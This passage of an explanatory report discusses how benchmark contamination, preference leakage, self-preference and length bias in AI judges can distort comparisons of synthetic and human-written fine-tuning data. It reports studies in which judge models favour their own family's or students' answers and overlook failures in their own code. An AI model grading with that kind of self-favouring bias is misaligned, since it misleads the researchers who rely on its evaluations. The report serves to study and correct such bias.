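Kocyigit and Yildirim used only the benchmarks' own training questions, so their experiment doesn't show how much ordinary instruction datasets differ in this respect. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found such a difference for books in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. Fine-tuning on human-written novels revived a great deal of memorized pretraining text, while fine-tuning on synthetic stories revived very little. If the same is true of benchmarks, the bias could favour human-written data. But a synthetic dataset that closely imitates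 a benchmark's format might have the opposite effect, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

The second base model that every comparison needs should therefore have open pretraining data, so that the researcher can search it for the benchmark instead of relying on weak tests. In this invented example, the researcher also uses a new test that neither base model could have seen:

| Base model | Synthetic dataset's lead, old benchmark | Synthetic dataset's lead, new test |
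|---|---|---|
| Closed data, has memorized the old benchmark | 4 pp | 2 pp |
| Open data, has not seen the old benchmark | 2 pp | 2 pp |

The lead is larger only where the model could have memorized the questions, which suggests that memorization accounts for the extra 2 points. If the second base model had also shown a smaller lead on the new test, a general difference between the models would have been a better explanation. With 500 questions per test, a 2-point effect would be too small to distinguish from noise, so this design needs larger tests or several benchmarks.

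Choosing a base model that is older than the benchmark would also work, but few are available. For 9 of the 11 benchmarks in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), none of the 12 models examined was old enough. Among the open models that Shi and colleagues considered, only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 have public data for all stages of training. Open data can still include benchmark questions. Both families were trained on GSM8K questions late in pretraining, although not on the held-out questions that Shi and colleagues checked.

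A more direct experiment would adapt Kocyigit and Yildirim's design. The researcher would continue pretraining an open model with and without planted copies of the benchmark, then fine-tune each version separately on each dataset. If the synthetic dataset's lead is larger on the contaminated version, fine-tuning on that dataset restores more of the leak's effect on benchmark scores. This takes two long pretraining runs and at least four fine-tuning runs, so it would suit a large study better than a routine comparison.

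## When the grader is an AI model

A dataset can have an advantage on a benchmark even if no test questions leaked into it or the base model's training data, because the grader may favour the kind of answer the dataset teaches. Chat benchmarks are the most vulnerable to this. A request such as "Write a short speech for a colleague who is retiring" has no single correct answer, so AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all use an AI model as the judge. On AlpacaEval, the judge compares answers from the tested model and a baseline model on 805 requests. The score is a win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. Arena-Hard works similarly with 500 harder questions.

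The judge might come from the same developer as the teacher, or it might give higher scores to the long, confident answers that the teacher tends to write. Searching the training data wouldn't reveal these problems, and new test prompts wouldn't remove them, since the same judge would grade the answers.

### Teachers that grade their own students

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave that name to the bias that arises when the teacher and the judge are related. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. They did the same with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The three teachers then judged the students in pairs. These are the AlpacaEval results for two of the Mistral students:

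| | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini as judge | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge preferred its own student, so a researcher with only one judge would have concluded that this judge's data was better. Leaked test questions can't explain the reversal between judges, because both students trained on the same prompts. Random judging errors are also an unlikely cause, since they pull a win rate towards 50% but not past it.

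To measure the bias, Li and colleagues defined a preference leakage score for two teachers i and j:

PLS = ½ [ (W(i,i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j,j) − A(j)) / A(j) ]

W(i,i) is the win rate of teacher i's student when teacher i is also the judge, and A(i) is that student's average win rate over both judges. GPT-4o's student averages 45.95% and Gemini's averages 54.05%, and each student's win rate is 9.15 points above its average when its own teacher judges. The score is therefore ½ (9.15/45.95 + 9.15/54.05), or 18.4%. For evenly matched students, the score is close to the change in win rate, in percentage points, when the judge changes, which is 18.3 here.

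The researchers then varied how closely the teachers and judges were related, using the same pair of developers and averaging over AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard:

| Relation between teacher and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher had trained on the judge's answers and now answered the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The same, with different prompts | 22.3% |
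| Same family and series (for example, GPT-4o taught and GPT-4 Turbo judged) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged) | 2.8% |

The second and third rows are the most worrying for anyone choosing a public dataset. The bias was almost as strong after an extra generation of training, so a dataset can carry a judge's preferences even if its listed teacher is a different model.

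The bias did not appear in every pairing. With GPT-4o and Llama, the score was −0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for the Qwen students. Perhaps neither judge was biased. But the score detects only preferences that the two judges don't share, so it would also be near zero if they had similar preferences and both favoured both students over a model trained on human-written answers.

Part of the bias comes from style. The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier was right 82.4% of the time about which of three students had written an answer. After another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. For Llama and Gemini it fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%, so something besides style matters too.

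### Newer evidence

In 2026 researchers mostly studied a related question, whether judges favour released models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers, with no model judging its own. A model received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own family's judge than from the other three.

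The researchers measured bias by comparing the support that different judges gave the same model, which keeps differences in answer quality from counting as bias. By this measure, the bias was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families made Qwen look biased by 16 points and Yi not biased at all, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst. The researchers also found that judges assigned about twice as high a probability per token to text from their own family, so familiarity may explain much of the preference. A student trained on a judge's own answers would presumably produce familiar text as well.

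Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, are more sceptical about self-preference. They looked at questions where a judge voted for its own answer even though another model's was better. As a control, they replaced the judge's answer with a similarly poor one from a third model, and the judge often voted for that too. On average, this kind of uncertainty about which answer was better accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in earlier experiments. The control doesn't overturn the reversal between GPT-4o and Gemini, but it is a good reason to be cautious about published bias figures.

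A more direct test of preference leakage found no consistent effect. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on up to 3,800 dental-coaching examples written by Claude, then had newer Claude and GPT models grade the outputs. If Claude favoured models trained on Claude's writing, its scores should have risen relative to GPT's as the training set grew. They rose significantly in three of 14 comparisons and fell significantly in six, and no measure showed the predicted rise for both fine-tuned models.

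This is weak evidence against the bias. The smallest training set had 1,000 examples, which may be enough to teach a style, and the design can't detect a bias that is the same at every size. Claude graded both students' correctness higher than GPT did at all three sizes, by 0.06 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude may be more lenient, or this may be the bias the researchers were looking for.

### Long answers

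Judges also tend to reward length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo with itself, which gives a win rate of 50% by definition. When they asked it to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. A dataset that teaches a model to write more could raise the model's win rate by many points in the same way.

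Their remedy is to estimate how much length affects the judge and then remove that part. They fit this equation to the judge's past decisions:

P = logistic( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) γₓ )

P is the probability that the judge prefers the tested model m to the baseline b. The first term is the difference in their general quality. In the second term, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph has less effect than the one before. The third term accounts for some requests being harder than others. To get the adjusted win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average P over all 805 requests.

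With this adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Some rankings also changed considerably. A fine-tuned Mistral model had outscored an older version of GPT-4 by 34.9% to 15.8%, with answers more than twice as long as GPT-4's. After the adjustment, they scored 30.0% and 30.2%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

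The length adjustment is worth using, but it doesn't remove the whole problem. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers moved one model's adjusted win rate between 23% and 29% just by changing how long its answers were. Li and colleagues also found preference leakage on the version of AlpacaEval that adjusts for length. Other features of style can still identify the writer. *Style over Substance* (2026) audited judges that compare descriptions of people's emotions. It found that knowing only which model wrote each description predicted the preferred one almost as well as a trained judge that read the text. Some of those models may have written better descriptions, so this may not all be bias.

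### The 2023 imitation study

Style can mislead people as well. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from public collections such as ShareGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the models did no better than their base models on tests of knowledge and programming, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

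The imitation models had learned the style of ChatGPT's answers. When ChatGPT used a list, the base model did so in 13% of cases and the imitation model in 81%. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings.

The drop on Natural Questions may overstate the loss of knowledge, because the test requires an exact match with a short reference answer and the training data was conversational. When the researchers instead trained the model on 6,000 synthetic questions in the style of the test, with answers of a few words, the score rose to 27%. They interpret the gain as successful imitation of one narrow ability, but these examples also trained the model on the answer format.

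Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation was no substitute for a better base model. That looks too pessimistic for reasoning, since Guha and colleagues trained a small model on a teacher's traces and it did well on a mathematics competition they had held back. But the finding about raters remains important, because a win with both human and AI judges may still reflect style.

### Which datasets benefit

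These biases mostly help synthetic data. Developers like to use the strongest available model both to write training data and to grade the results, which gives synthetic data a link to the judge that human-written data lacks. When Li and colleagues mixed synthetic and human-written examples, the bias grew with the share of synthetic ones. Models also tend to write longer and more neatly structured answers than volunteers do. These biases probably explain part of ShareGPT's large lead over FLAN in the *Camels* study, which used GPT-4 as the judge.

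Grader bias can also work against synthetic data. A GPT judge might favour ShareGPT, which has human prompts and ChatGPT answers, over Magpie, which was generated entirely by Llama. Synthetic answers from a terse teacher model could lose to longer human-written ones. And if synthetic answers are longer because they contain more useful information, adjusting for length removes a real advantage and favours the shorter human-written ones.

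### A crossed table of teachers and judges

The best way to isolate the bias is to have two teachers answer the same prompts and use both as judges. In this invented example, a researcher also trains a model on a human-written public dataset. The table shows how often each synthetic student beats that model:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A's student | 62% | 54% | 58% |
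| Teacher B's student | 55% | 57% | 56% |

Teacher A's data looks 7 points better than teacher B's with judge A alone, and 3 points worse with judge B alone. The students' win rate averages 59.5% when their own teacher is the judge and 54.5% when the other teacher is, so having their own teacher as judge adds 5 points. Averaging the two judges' results cancels this effect if the judges are equally biased, and leaves teacher A's data 2 points ahead.

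The average does not show whether synthetic data is better than the public dataset, because both judges may score machine-written style higher. Suppose blind human raters put the two students' win rates at 50% and 48%. Teacher A's data is still 2 points ahead of teacher B's, but the judges have overrated both students by 8 points, and the synthetic datasets have no advantage over the public one. With 300 human comparisons per student, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.9 points, which is small enough to detect a gap of 8 points but not one of 2. The imitation study suggests using raters who know the subject and have time to check facts.

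A third judge from an unrelated developer is cheaper than human raters, but it may not be fully independent. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that training on other models' outputs can give models from different developers similar habits. Using several judges helps, but Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Each judge should also grade every pair of answers in both orders, because swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases in Awuni and colleagues' experiment. If a judge model helped to filter the training data or choose the settings, a different one should grade the final models.

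Researchers can avoid AI judges on tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic, code that must pass tests, or instructions like "use no commas". A program has to do the checking, because a model can favor its own work even when the criteria are objective. When Pombal and colleagues asked models whether programs met objective requirements, GPT-5 rarely overlooked a failure, but it was about 20 times as likely to do so in its own code as in an unrelated model's.

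Chat ability is a different skill from arithmetic or programming, so a synthetic dataset that outperforms public data only on chat benchmarks may still have taught the model something useful. But if its lead shrinks with a different judge model or with human raters, the researcher should report the smaller lead.
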